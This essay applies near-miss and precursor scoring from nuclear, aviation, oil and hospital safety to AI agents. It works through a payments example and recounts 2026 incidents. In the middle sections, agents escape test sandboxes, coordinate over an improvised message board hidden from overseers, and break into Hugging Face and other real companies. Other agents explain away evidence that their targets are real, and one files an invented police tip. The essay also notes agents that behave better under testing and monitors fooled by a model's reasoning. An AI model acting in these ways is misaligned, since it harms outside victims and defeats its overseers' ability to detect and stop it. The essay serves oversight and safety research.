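Sometimes the missing barrier is a check that the agent should have made itself. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as customer service agents for an airline, with 200 simulated conversations each. A customer might ask to cancel a booking made that morning, which the airline's policy allows within 24 hours. Some agents cancelled without looking up the booking date. The customer was telling the truth, so the result was correct, and a test that examined only the result would have passed the agent. Across the six models, agents reached the correct result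 without making a required check in 8–17% of the conversations in which they changed a booking.

Rabinovich and colleagues call all of these near misses, but whether one is a precursor depends on how often customers lie. Suppose one in 50 customers who ask for such a refund gives a false date, and nobody else checks. Each skipped check then has a 2% chance of leading to an improper refund. The analyst still uses the 2% figure even though this customer was honest.

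Skipped checks may be too common to treat each one as an alarm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in tasks that ended correctly, a standard agent had skipped a required lookup before 25% of its changes to airline data and 48% of its changes to retail data. In the airline study, the models with more near misses also did not clearly break more rules outright. Six models are too few to settle whether the two are related, but this is a reason to be wary of unweighted counts.

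### Which blocked actions are only noise

Many blocked actions could not have led to an accident. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts rule-breaking tool calls into five kinds: those that have the wrong format, conflict with the state of the system (such as cancelling a flight that has already left), come at the wrong time, lack authorisation, or request something that the policy forbids even with the user's approval. A payment request with no account number has the wrong format and could not lead to a loss, because no bank could act on it, but an unauthorised request to open payroll files could.

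Breaches of procedure can also be harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined agents' records for broken rules that a check of the final result would miss. In 449 of 723 instances, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules prohibited. This often made no difference to the outcome. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Skipping the calculator is a better candidate for a precursor if the result determines how much somebody gets paid.

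Retries can also inflate the number of events, because an agent that receives an error message may send the same request several times. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) found that retries multiplied tool calls by about 3.8 under the loosest rules it tested and by 1.4 under the strictest. The strictest rules also cut the share of tasks completed from 36% to 7%, so they are not an attractive solution. It makes more sense to count identical retries as one event when scoring. If the agent responds to a block by trying a different route to the same forbidden file, the analyst should count that separately, because it tests a different barrier.

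NASA had a similar problem sorting faults on the space shuttle. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes three trial sessions in 2007 and 2008 in which engineers developed rules for discarding minor faults. One rule let them discard a failure if the shuttle still had a working backup, the same cause could not disable that backup, and the failure could not set off others or damage nearby equipment.

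The same rule works well for agents. If the payee check blocks a mistyped account number, the event is noise, because the approver and the recall remain and a typing error can't affect either of them. If the check blocks a payment because planted text has taken control of the agent, the company should investigate, since that text might also contain instructions to mislead the approver.

Maggio and colleagues also let engineers discard faults in instruments that nobody used for warnings, control or immediate decisions. Under that rule, a team could discard a fault in a chart of last month's payments, but not one in a monitor that alerts staff to suspicious payments.

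"Noise" here means only that an event doesn't need its own score. The company should still count these events to help estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Scoring the payments agent

Suppose the payments company's payee check misses 2% of wrong payments, the approver misses 10% of those that reach them, and an attempt to recall the money fails half the time. If the agent starts a wrong payment, the probability of a loss is

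$$0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.001$$

This is also the score for a wrong payment that the payee check stops. As in the nuclear method, a barrier that worked keeps its usual failure rate, and one that failed gets a 1:

| How far the wrong payment got | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The payee check stopped it | 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.001 |
| It passed the check and the approver stopped it | 1 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.05 |
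| It passed both and the bank recovered the money | 1 × 1 × 0.50 | 0.5 |
| The company lost the money | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |

The first three events did no harm, but the payment the approver stopped scores 50 times as high as the one the payee check stopped.

The company also needs a threshold. The NRC's threshold of one in a million would be far too low, because even the payment that the payee check stopped has a score a thousand times higher, and a lost payment is much less serious than a meltdown. Suppose a typical invoice is for €40,000 and a proper investigation costs about €400 in staff time. A score of 0.01 corresponds to an average loss of €400, so the company might reasonably set its threshold there. A wrong payment would then count as a precursor if it reached the approver, but not if the payee check stopped it.

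For a degraded condition, the analyst also needs to know how often wrong payments start. Say the agent makes 100 payments a day and one in 2,000 is wrong. If the payee check stops working for a weekend, there is about a 10% chance that a wrong payment will start during those two days. The added probability of a loss is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.02) \times 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.0049$$

So a weekend on which nothing went wrong gets a score about five times as high as a forged invoice that the payee check blocked. The score rises by about 0.00245 a day, and the fault becomes a precursor on the fifth day.

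If the agent has permission to edit supplier records, a forger may persuade it to change a supplier's record before the payee check runs. The check is then certain to approve the payment, so any such attack scores at least 0.05 from the moment the agent changes the record. The 0.001 the company calculated for ordinary mistakes doesn't apply to these attacks, although the check still works as well against mistyped account numbers.

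### When barriers fail together

The approver's 10% failure rate assumes that they look at the invoice. Suppose they are busy and read only the agent's summary, which says "regular supplier, bank details verified". The agent wrote that summary after accepting the forger's instructions, so it repeats the mistake that the approver is supposed to catch. If the approver now misses half of the wrong payments, one that passes the payee check scores

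$$1 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.25$$

That is five times the earlier score, although the company nominally still has the same three barriers. The score for a payment that the payee check stops also rises fivefold, to 0.005.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated organisation, tells its graders to "judge the work, never the agent's report of it." Approvers should do the same. The company could show them the original invoice and the supplier's previous account number directly from its records, without the agent's description.

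Barriers can fail together even if nobody relies on the agent. Suppose one forgery in ten is expertly made. The payee check catches every crude forgery but misses 20% of the expert ones, so it misses 2% overall. The approver misses 5% of crude forgeries and 55% of expert ones, which averages out at 10%. Both averages match the original example. But only expert forgeries pass the payee check, and the approver misses 55% of those. A forgery that passes the check should therefore score 0.275 rather than the 0.05 originally calculated.

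To avoid this mistake, the company has to measure the approver's failure rate on fraudulent payments that the payee check has already missed. It could add convincing test forgeries to the approver's queue and count how many are approved. The same problem would affect an automated monitor that runs on the same model as the agent, because the same text may well fool both.

### Why this is harder than for a reactor

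Nuclear analysts have a risk model for each plant and generally agree on the accident they want to prevent. AI agents do many different jobs, and a single agent might lose money, leak personal data or delete files. Each of these accidents needs its own event tree, which the company has to redraw whenever it gives the agent a new tool. Even careful models leave things out. When the NASA engineers examined one shuttle fault in more detail, they found that the accident it could cause was missing from the shuttle's risk model because earlier analysts had removed it as too unlikely.

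AI companies also have much less data about failures. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses and no standard way to classify incidents, so companies cannot easily pool their records as nuclear plants do. A company's own tests may leave it very uncertain about failure rates. If an approver misses two of 20 test forgeries, the best estimate of their failure rate is 10%, but the 95% range runs from about 1% to 32%. If the bank recovers the money in five of ten test cases, the 95% range for the recall failure rate is 19% to 81%. A payment stopped by the approver would score about 0.002 using the low ends of both ranges and 0.26 using the high ends.

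Detecting near misses can introduce similar errors. For one of the models that Rabinovich and colleagues tested, a human reader found near misses in 7% of the conversations. One automated detector also flagged 7%, but another flagged 17% because it often failed to find lookups that the agent had made.

Companies can test software more cheaply than reactors. For example, they could run an agent through thousands of forged invoices in a copy of the payment system. But if the agent behaves more carefully when a situation looks like a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. An agent that obeys the instructions in 1% of forged invoices during tests but 5% at work would make five times as many wrong payments on them as the company expected.

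The monitor may have the same weakness if it relies on the agent's written reasoning. According to research cited by Ezell and colleagues, penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour.

A new model version can make old estimates unreliable, and it won't necessarily be safer in every respect. *LEANGUARD* tested five models without any guard. In ordinary customer service tasks, the two smallest broke the rules in about 15% of cases and the three larger ones in 5–8%. But in a separate test with deliberate attacks, direct attacks succeeded 47% of the time against the smallest model and 74% of the time against a larger one. All the models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the most capable ones. Still, a company that upgrades its agent could see fewer mistyped account numbers but more successful forgeries.

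Some of the payments company's figures should still hold after an upgrade, because the payee check and the bank's recall process don't depend on the model. The approver's failure rate may change if the new agent writes more convincing summaries, and the rate of wrong payments will probably change too. The company should be more cautious about reusing scores for degraded conditions than scores for initiating events, because only the scores for degraded conditions depend on the rate of wrong payments.

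### Grading by what could have happened

The oil industry has a simpler method that requires no event tree. Since 2000, the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) has gathered accounts from its members for its *High potential event reports*, which cover incidents and near misses that could realistically have killed someone in other circumstances. IOGP's *Fatality and Permanent Impairment injury definitions* uses a slightly narrower wording, "under slightly different circumstances". IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) includes a supplement with companies' accounts of such events from 2025.

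Grading incidents by how severe they could have been gives a regulator something to track in a year without deaths. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, recorded no fatal accidents on the Norwegian continental shelf in 2025, but it recorded 34 near misses, excluding those involving helicopters, that could have become major accidents. The annual number of these near misses has been stable since 2013.

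A company could apply this to its agents immediately, grading each event by the worst outcome that could realistically have followed, such as a loss of more than €100,000 or a leak of customers' data. Staff would not have to estimate how often the approver misses a forgery, but they would still have to decide what counts as realistic. The British railway ratings suggest that people don't judge this reliably.

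The main disadvantage is that severity grading doesn't show how close an event came to causing harm. A forged invoice for €2 million gets the same grade whether the payee check blocked it or the bank recovered the money at the last minute. But the probability score has the opposite problem, because it treats a €200 payment like a €2 million one. Multiplying the score by the amount at stake fixes both:

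| Event | Score | Amount | Score × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payee check stops a €2 million forgery | 0.001 | €2,000,000 | €2,000 |
| The bank recovers a wrong payment of €200 | 0.5 | €200 | €100 |

This works for financial losses but is harder to apply to harms such as a leak of medical records, which have no obvious price. A company with little data could start by grading events by potential severity, then estimate probabilities only for the worst ones.

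NASA's method is another compromise. Engineers roughly graded how likely a fault was to become a serious failure and how likely that failure was to end in disaster, then combined the two grades. They needed at least two kinds of evidence to call either step "unlikely", and they could not cite past success as evidence that something would not happen. The rule about past success would be useful for a company whose agent has made 1,000 payments without a loss, because the company could not cite that record as evidence that a loss would not happen.

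### An attempt with humanoid robots

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) tries to estimate how likely humanoid robots are to have accidents, using precursors such as a slipping foot or a weakening grip. The robots work alongside people in factories and can fall on someone or hit them with a swinging arm. Wen collected 126 events from research papers, industry reports and online videos, and identified 241 precursors. About 73% of the accidents involved at least two precursors that overlapped within roughly a second.

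Wen then used a formula to turn precursors into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-cq}}{1 + e^{-a(m-b)}}$$

Here *m* is the number of different kinds of precursor within a short period, and *q* is how many times precursors occurred. Wen chose the other values to fit the dataset as a whole, setting *a* to 1.6, *b* to 2 and *c* to 1.2. The probability rises steeply once *m* passes *b*.

In a simulation, the robot's foot slipped, its torso twisted half a second later, and its centre of mass then moved too far to one side. The estimated probability of an accident rose from 0.12 to 0.46 to 0.81. When it exceeded 0.7, the robot stopped its next step, extended its arms and stiffened its joints, which prevented the fall.

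Wen states that "no experimental validation is claimed." The simulation shows what the robot would do if the probabilities were right, but it doesn't test whether they are. The probabilities depend heavily on the settings. Wen changed *b* by one in each direction and found that risk still rose as precursors accumulated. But putting those values into the formula changes the probability for two precursors from about 0.45 to 0.15 or 0.76. With the higher figure, the robot would intervene half a second earlier.

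The formula also assumes that precursors are independent, although a slipping foot can make the torso twist. It gives every kind of precursor the same weight, so a brief loss of vision counts as much as a loss of balance.

Wen's data collection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for software agents. Wen counted a deviation as a precursor only if a hazard followed, so the dataset can show what fraction of falls came after a slip, but not what fraction of slips led to a fall. If robots' feet slip thousands of times for every fall, a single slip is much less dangerous than the formula suggests. To measure how often slips lead to falls, somebody would have to watch robots during ordinary work and also count the harmless slips.

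## Did warning events precede the serious agent incidents of 2026?

Warnings came before the most serious agent incident described so far, the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI staff saw agents getting out of their test environment more than six weeks beforehand, and two later alerts led them to discover more serious activity. By contrast, agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke into outside organisations from January onwards, and nobody noticed until late July.

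### How the Hugging Face breach developed

The technical report OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

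The trouble started during training on 8 May, when an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried and failed to get onto the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent with a similar task left a message on the service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI pieced this together later and does not mention anyone noticing at the time.

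Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe what it did with the information.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

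The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy activity took the service down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. But the leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

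Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

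Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert.

### What each rule would have done

Suppose OpenAI had used one of two rules for when to tighten oversight of its agents. The first applies once agents have harmed somebody outside the company, and the second applies when an event has more than a 1% chance of ending in such harm.

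| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | Would a harm count have acted? | Would a precursor rule have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Apparently nothing | No | No, because nobody had an event to score |
| 26 May | One team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | No | Possibly |
| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff knew that agents were moving through the internal network | No | Probably |
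| 5–7 July | Responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service | No, unless it included damage to OpenAI | Yes |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the attack in progress | No | Only because of the earlier events |
| 20 July | OpenAI had evidence linking its agents to the breach | Yes | Yes |

Counting harms would have triggered more oversight a week after the attack ended, and it would not have done so even then if the count covered only the incidents California requires developers to report.

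The answer for 26 May is uncertain because it depends on a number that nobody had good evidence for. Once an agent has reached the internet, its isolation has failed, and the remaining chance of harm is

$$P = a \times b \times c$$

where *a* is the chance that the agent attacks an outside organisation, *b* the chance that staff fail to stop it, and *c* the chance that the target's defences fail. Say *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, both invented figures. If *a* is 1%, the score is 0.001, well below the threshold. If *a* is 50%, the score is 0.05, well above it.

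OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, so staff in May would have had little reason to choose 50%. Agents had already attacked outside organisations during Anthropic's tests, but nobody had found those incidents yet, so they could not have affected anyone's estimate.

The case for acting on 27 June is stronger. The agents were already moving through a network they should not have been exploring, in an evaluation that asked them to exploit software. Letting the evaluation continue also weakened a barrier. If staff will not intervene, *b* rises from 0.5 to 1 and the score doubles. With *a* at 8%, for example, the score would rise from 0.008 to 0.016 and cross the threshold.

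The number of agents matters too. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. The agents weren't independent, though, because those on the message board drew others in.

By 5 July, almost any reasonable precursor rule would have required OpenAI to tighten oversight. OpenAI did tighten it, but agents got out again about a day after the evaluations restarted. So a rule can trigger at the right time and still fail if the response is too weak. It might have helped more to bar OpenAI from restarting the evaluations until it found out why the agents kept trying to get out, much as the NRC checks that a plant has met its commitments before relaxing oversight.

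### The early events had some of the same causes

The weakness that let the agents out on 8 July was different from the ones OpenAI had just fixed, so the earlier events were a poor guide to the technical fault behind the later one. The other causes of the earlier and later events were much more similar.

One warning sign was that agents had tasks they could not complete. The agents in early May had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very difficult rather than impossible, but OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant reason why agents began probing the sandbox.

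The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the period when agents had the first message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles and improvising ways to communicate, and thinks this probably made the message board a more obvious idea during the evaluation. So the events in May were a warning of the breach and may also have helped cause it. If the team that saw them had got the training stopped, that might have removed part of the cause.

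OpenAI's later review of one training run also illustrates why a company should weight events by severity. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. But OpenAI chose this run because it contributed to the model behind the attack, and it hasn't published the same figures for runs that led to no breach.

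### Anthropic's incidents went unseen

Anthropic has reported four serious incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In these tests, an agent was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access, and in all four incidents it broke into real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three serious agent incidents, the earliest from April. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from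 January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July, a day after it began a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the misconfiguration, and the two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. A rule requiring more oversight after a single harmful incident should have taken effect in January, but nobody knew then that an incident had occurred.

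A precursor rule would have had the same problem unless someone had checked the test environments. The open internet connection was a degraded condition, and a check before each test could have revealed it even if no agent had ever used it. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented all four incidents, so fixing the fault after the January incident and checking the partner's other tests for it would probably have prevented the other three.

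The agents' own behaviour was also a cause, and Anthropic changed its mind about how much it mattered. In July, it thought the agents had attacked real systems mainly because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the agents tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in the reports it publishes with new models. So it had some warning, though its checks before release had not shown that the behaviour could become this severe.

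Anthropic investigated by restarting the models from particular points in the incidents. The research model had stopped its attack in the real incident, but it continued in most of the reruns. An analyst who treated the agent's restraint as a reliable barrier would have scored the event too low. Nuclear analysts can't replay an accident, so they have to estimate how often a barrier that worked might have failed, but a company can sometimes measure this for an agent by rerunning it.

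### The fake police tip

Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), lists cases in which Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, or got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

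In one case, Anthropic had sent a model to random websites and told it to complete tasks there. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder. The notification email went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later. This was close to a near miss, and the damage was limited mostly by luck, since spam filters are not designed to catch false witness statements.

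The tip came after the January and April break-ins, so it could not have warned anyone about them. Its cause was also partly different, because Anthropic had given the model internet access on purpose and no isolation had failed. Like the break-ins, it involved an agent taking a harmful or unauthorised step to finish its task. That similarity is a reason to look for a common weakness in the models, but it doesn't show that a rise in minor events predicts a serious one.

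Outsiders also cannot calculate how common the minor events are. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

### How many similar alerts came to nothing?

The on-call staff on 27 June could not know that the events they were seeing would end in the Hugging Face breach, which makes those events easier to read as a series of warnings in hindsight. To judge the staff's decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI had received and how many had led to nothing, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

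Whether staff should have stopped the evaluation after the 27 June alert depends on how often similar alerts lead to breaches. Suppose that stopping an evaluation costs $50,000 in lost time and a breach costs $5 million. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one in 100 such alerts would otherwise end in a breach. If the 27 June alert was one of 20 similar alerts, and only that one led to a breach, staff should have stopped the evaluation. If it was one of 2,000, letting the evaluation run may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Even one breach in 20 alerts would be weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%.

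Many similar events apparently led to no serious incident. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload used other people's accounts to create material on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's models had exploited various faults in its own sandboxes without compromising anything outside them. An analyst would need to count harmless cases like these, but Anthropic doesn't give a number.

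The largest published figure comes from Anthropic, whose software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A closer review found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one serious run for every 1.3 million flags. But a web address in a transcript could be enough to trigger a flag, so we can learn little from this ratio about a case like 27 June, in which responders had confirmed that agents were moving through the network.

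Some warnings also look like false alarms because somebody acted on them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after noticing that the model was learning to cheat at its tasks. No known serious incident followed from that training, but we can't tell whether discarding it prevented one.

The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report for what staff knew before the attack and when they knew it. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings. METR's independent report examines the attack in detail but contains little about the warnings. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the May events, the company's own investigation and the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

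### Missed, or seen and accepted

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have seen the first messages in May, and nobody at Anthropic saw the break-ins as they happened. A precursor score would not have helped in those cases without better monitoring, because staff can't score an event they don't know about. Anthropic admits that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

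On 27 June, staff saw the warning and judged it acceptable. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false positives. The flawed tasks stayed in use too long, and Anthropic suspects this may have contributed to its incidents. A score could help because reviewers would have to state how likely they think harm is and which barriers they are relying on.

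Reviewers who think an alert is harmless will probably give it a low score. A company could partly avoid this the way the NRC does, by using a ready-made risk model and a second analyst, preferably one who loses nothing when an evaluation stops.

The 26 May warning doesn't fit neatly into either group. One team saw it, but the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A score would have helped only if the team had recorded it somewhere those leaders would look.

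OpenAI responded to the breach by immediately shutting down ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then strengthened the isolation of its test environments and began expanding its use of automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

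The new procedure for alerts is simpler than a precursor rule. When a monitor raises a serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this procedure had applied on 27 June, staff should have paused the evaluation without needing to estimate the chance of a breach, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. But the procedure could cause many unnecessary pauses, and OpenAI's August report gives no estimate of how many.

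The procedure also depends on the monitors detecting the right things. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it expanded them after learning what had happened, so this is an easier test than detecting the next problem. Anthropic ran a similar test on some of its new monitors and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

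## Why do near misses go unreported, and what would change that?

Automated monitors miss some of what agents do, so a company also depends on its staff to report near misses. Hospitals and factories have relied on such reports for decades, and researchers who checked them found that staff had left many events unreported.

### Checking reports against patients' records

Hospitals can check their reporting systems against patients' notes, which record what happened whether or not anyone files a report. In a 1995 study that Tamuz cites, Cullen and colleagues found 54 cases of harm caused by drugs. Staff had filed incident reports on three of them, including two of the 26 serious or life-threatening cases. The sample was small, so the true overall reporting rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%, but even 15% would be low.

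A larger American review explains some of the gap. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems captured only 14% of the events in which care harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In about 62% of all harmful events, staff saw nothing to report. In another 25%, they usually reported that kind of event but hadn't this time.

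Both studies counted patients who came to harm. Near misses probably go unreported even more often, because nobody is ill afterwards and the notes may contain nothing unusual.

### What keeps an event out of the system

Sometimes nobody notices the event at the time, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company could ask its agents to report their own mistakes, but relying on those reports would be unwise. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives them incentives to mislead testers and investigators.

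Even when people notice a near miss, reporting it takes time. The highest estimate that Wei and Heim cite is 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that rate, if each report took 15 minutes, staff would spend 75 hours on reports for each harmful event. Few managers would allow that for events that seem trivial.

People also fear blame. Tamuz points out that organisations often use the same information to discipline staff and to look for precursors, which discourages staff from providing it. At the payments company, the person best placed to report that the agent changed a supplier's bank details may be the one who gave it permission.

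Fear may not be the main reason near misses go unreported. The safety researchers Tjerk van der Schaaf and Lisette Kanse asked workers at a chemical plant to keep confidential diaries of mistakes they had made and then corrected. The plant already had a near-miss reporting system, but such mistakes hardly ever appeared in it. Workers seldom gave fear or shame as the reason. More often, they saw nothing to learn from a mistake that had no consequences.

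That is a serious gap for a precursor rule, because a mistake that someone corrects also tests a barrier. Suppose 100 wrong payments get past a large company's payee check in a year. The approver stops 90 of them but reports only 18. The company learns of all ten that the approver misses, because the bank has to recall them.

| | What happened | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that passed the payee check | 100 | 28 |
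| Stopped by the approver | 90 | 18 |
| Missed by the approver | 10 | 10 |
| Approver's failure rate | 10% | 36% |

The company would conclude that its approver is careless and its payee check is fairly good. It might hire a second approver when it should fix the check.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because people judge them as successes. In one experiment, participants assessed a manager who made the same questionable decisions on a space mission that either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and more highly than after the failure.

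In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on. They learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40%. The people who knew about the earlier escapes were just more comfortable taking it. Some of the difference between the groups could have been sensible if the 40% figure had been only a guess, because a run of safe drives would then have been a reason to lower it.

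Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that near misses can make people less likely to protect themselves against later storms. Expertise does not seem to remove this effect, since Newswise, a press release service, reports that it held for professional risk experts as well as the general public.

How people describe a near miss affects how they respond to it. According to PreventionWeb, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make the system look strong, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look weak. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

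Much of this evidence comes from people responding to imaginary situations, so the effect in real workplaces may be smaller or larger. Still, a company can easily act on it by changing its reporting form. "Approver rejected invoice" describes a success, but the same event is much more likely to worry somebody if the report says "The payee check failed, and €40,000 would have gone to a forger if the approver had not remembered where the supplier banks."

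### More reports from fewer events

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and on what share of them people report:

$$\text{reports} = \text{events} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose a company runs a campaign to encourage reporting and also makes its agent safer:

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happen | 200 | 120 |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 50% |
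| Reports | 40 | 60 |

Near misses fall by 40%, but reports rise by 50%. A rule that tightened oversight at 50 reports would restrict the agent in the safer year but not in the more dangerous one. Dividing reports by the number of payments would not help, because the error comes from a change in the share of near misses that are reported.

Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital units, which Tamuz cites on underreporting, found more recorded drug errors in the better-led units, probably because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. Ranking the units by recorded errors would have put some of the better-led ones at the bottom.

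Tamuz therefore warns that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Automatic detection gives steadier counts. Since 1986, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has used computers in air traffic control centres to detect when aircraft get too close together. But the computers are less useful for finding out why the aircraft got too close. Voluntary reports showed that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a deadly distraction, which measuring the distance between aircraft would not have shown.

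### When a report brings more oversight

The reasons above would keep near misses unreported even if reports had no consequences. A precursor rule also gives companies a reason to hide them, because each report brings a company closer to restrictions that cost it money.

Suppose the payments company must tighten oversight when its precursor index reaches 0.5 in a quarter. Each wrong payment that only the approver stops adds 0.05, so 12 of them bring the index to 0.6. If staff leave out three, the index falls to 0.45 and the company doesn't have to tighten oversight. Making the agent safer might take weeks of engineering, while leaving out three reports takes no effort. A regulator couldn't tell from the index whether the agent had become safer or staff had left out reports.

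One remedy is to count a hidden event more heavily if somebody finds it. If an event has a score of *s*, reporting it adds *s* to the index. If auditors find a fraction *d* of hidden events and multiply their scores by *k*, hiding it adds *d* × *k* × *s* on average. Reporting is then the better choice only if

$$d \times k > 1$$

If auditors find one hidden event in ten, they must count each one they find more than ten times to make reporting the better choice for the company. If they find half, doubling the score only makes the company indifferent between reporting and hiding. The American nuclear industry has inspectors at every plant and severe penalties for concealment, so both the detection rate (*d*) and the penalty multiplier (*k*) are high.

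A regulator could also encourage companies to report events themselves by waiving fines and legal claims, while still requiring them to restrict the agent. Self-reported events should count fully toward the score, because a forged payment that the approver nearly missed is just as dangerous when the company admits to it. Companies would still have some incentive to hide events, because restrictions are expensive too.

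### California's self-driving cars

California has already collected reports of a kind of near miss from companies that had reasons to keep the number low. Under rules that began in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement was when the technology failed and the car left self-driving mode, or when the test driver had to take over for safety.

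Google's first report covered about 424,000 miles and 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the car detected a fault, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. Google then simulated what would have happened if those drivers had not stepped in, and found that the car would have hit something in 13 cases. This is close to precursor analysis, since Google was estimating what would have followed if the last barrier had failed. But the headline figure counted all 341 events equally.

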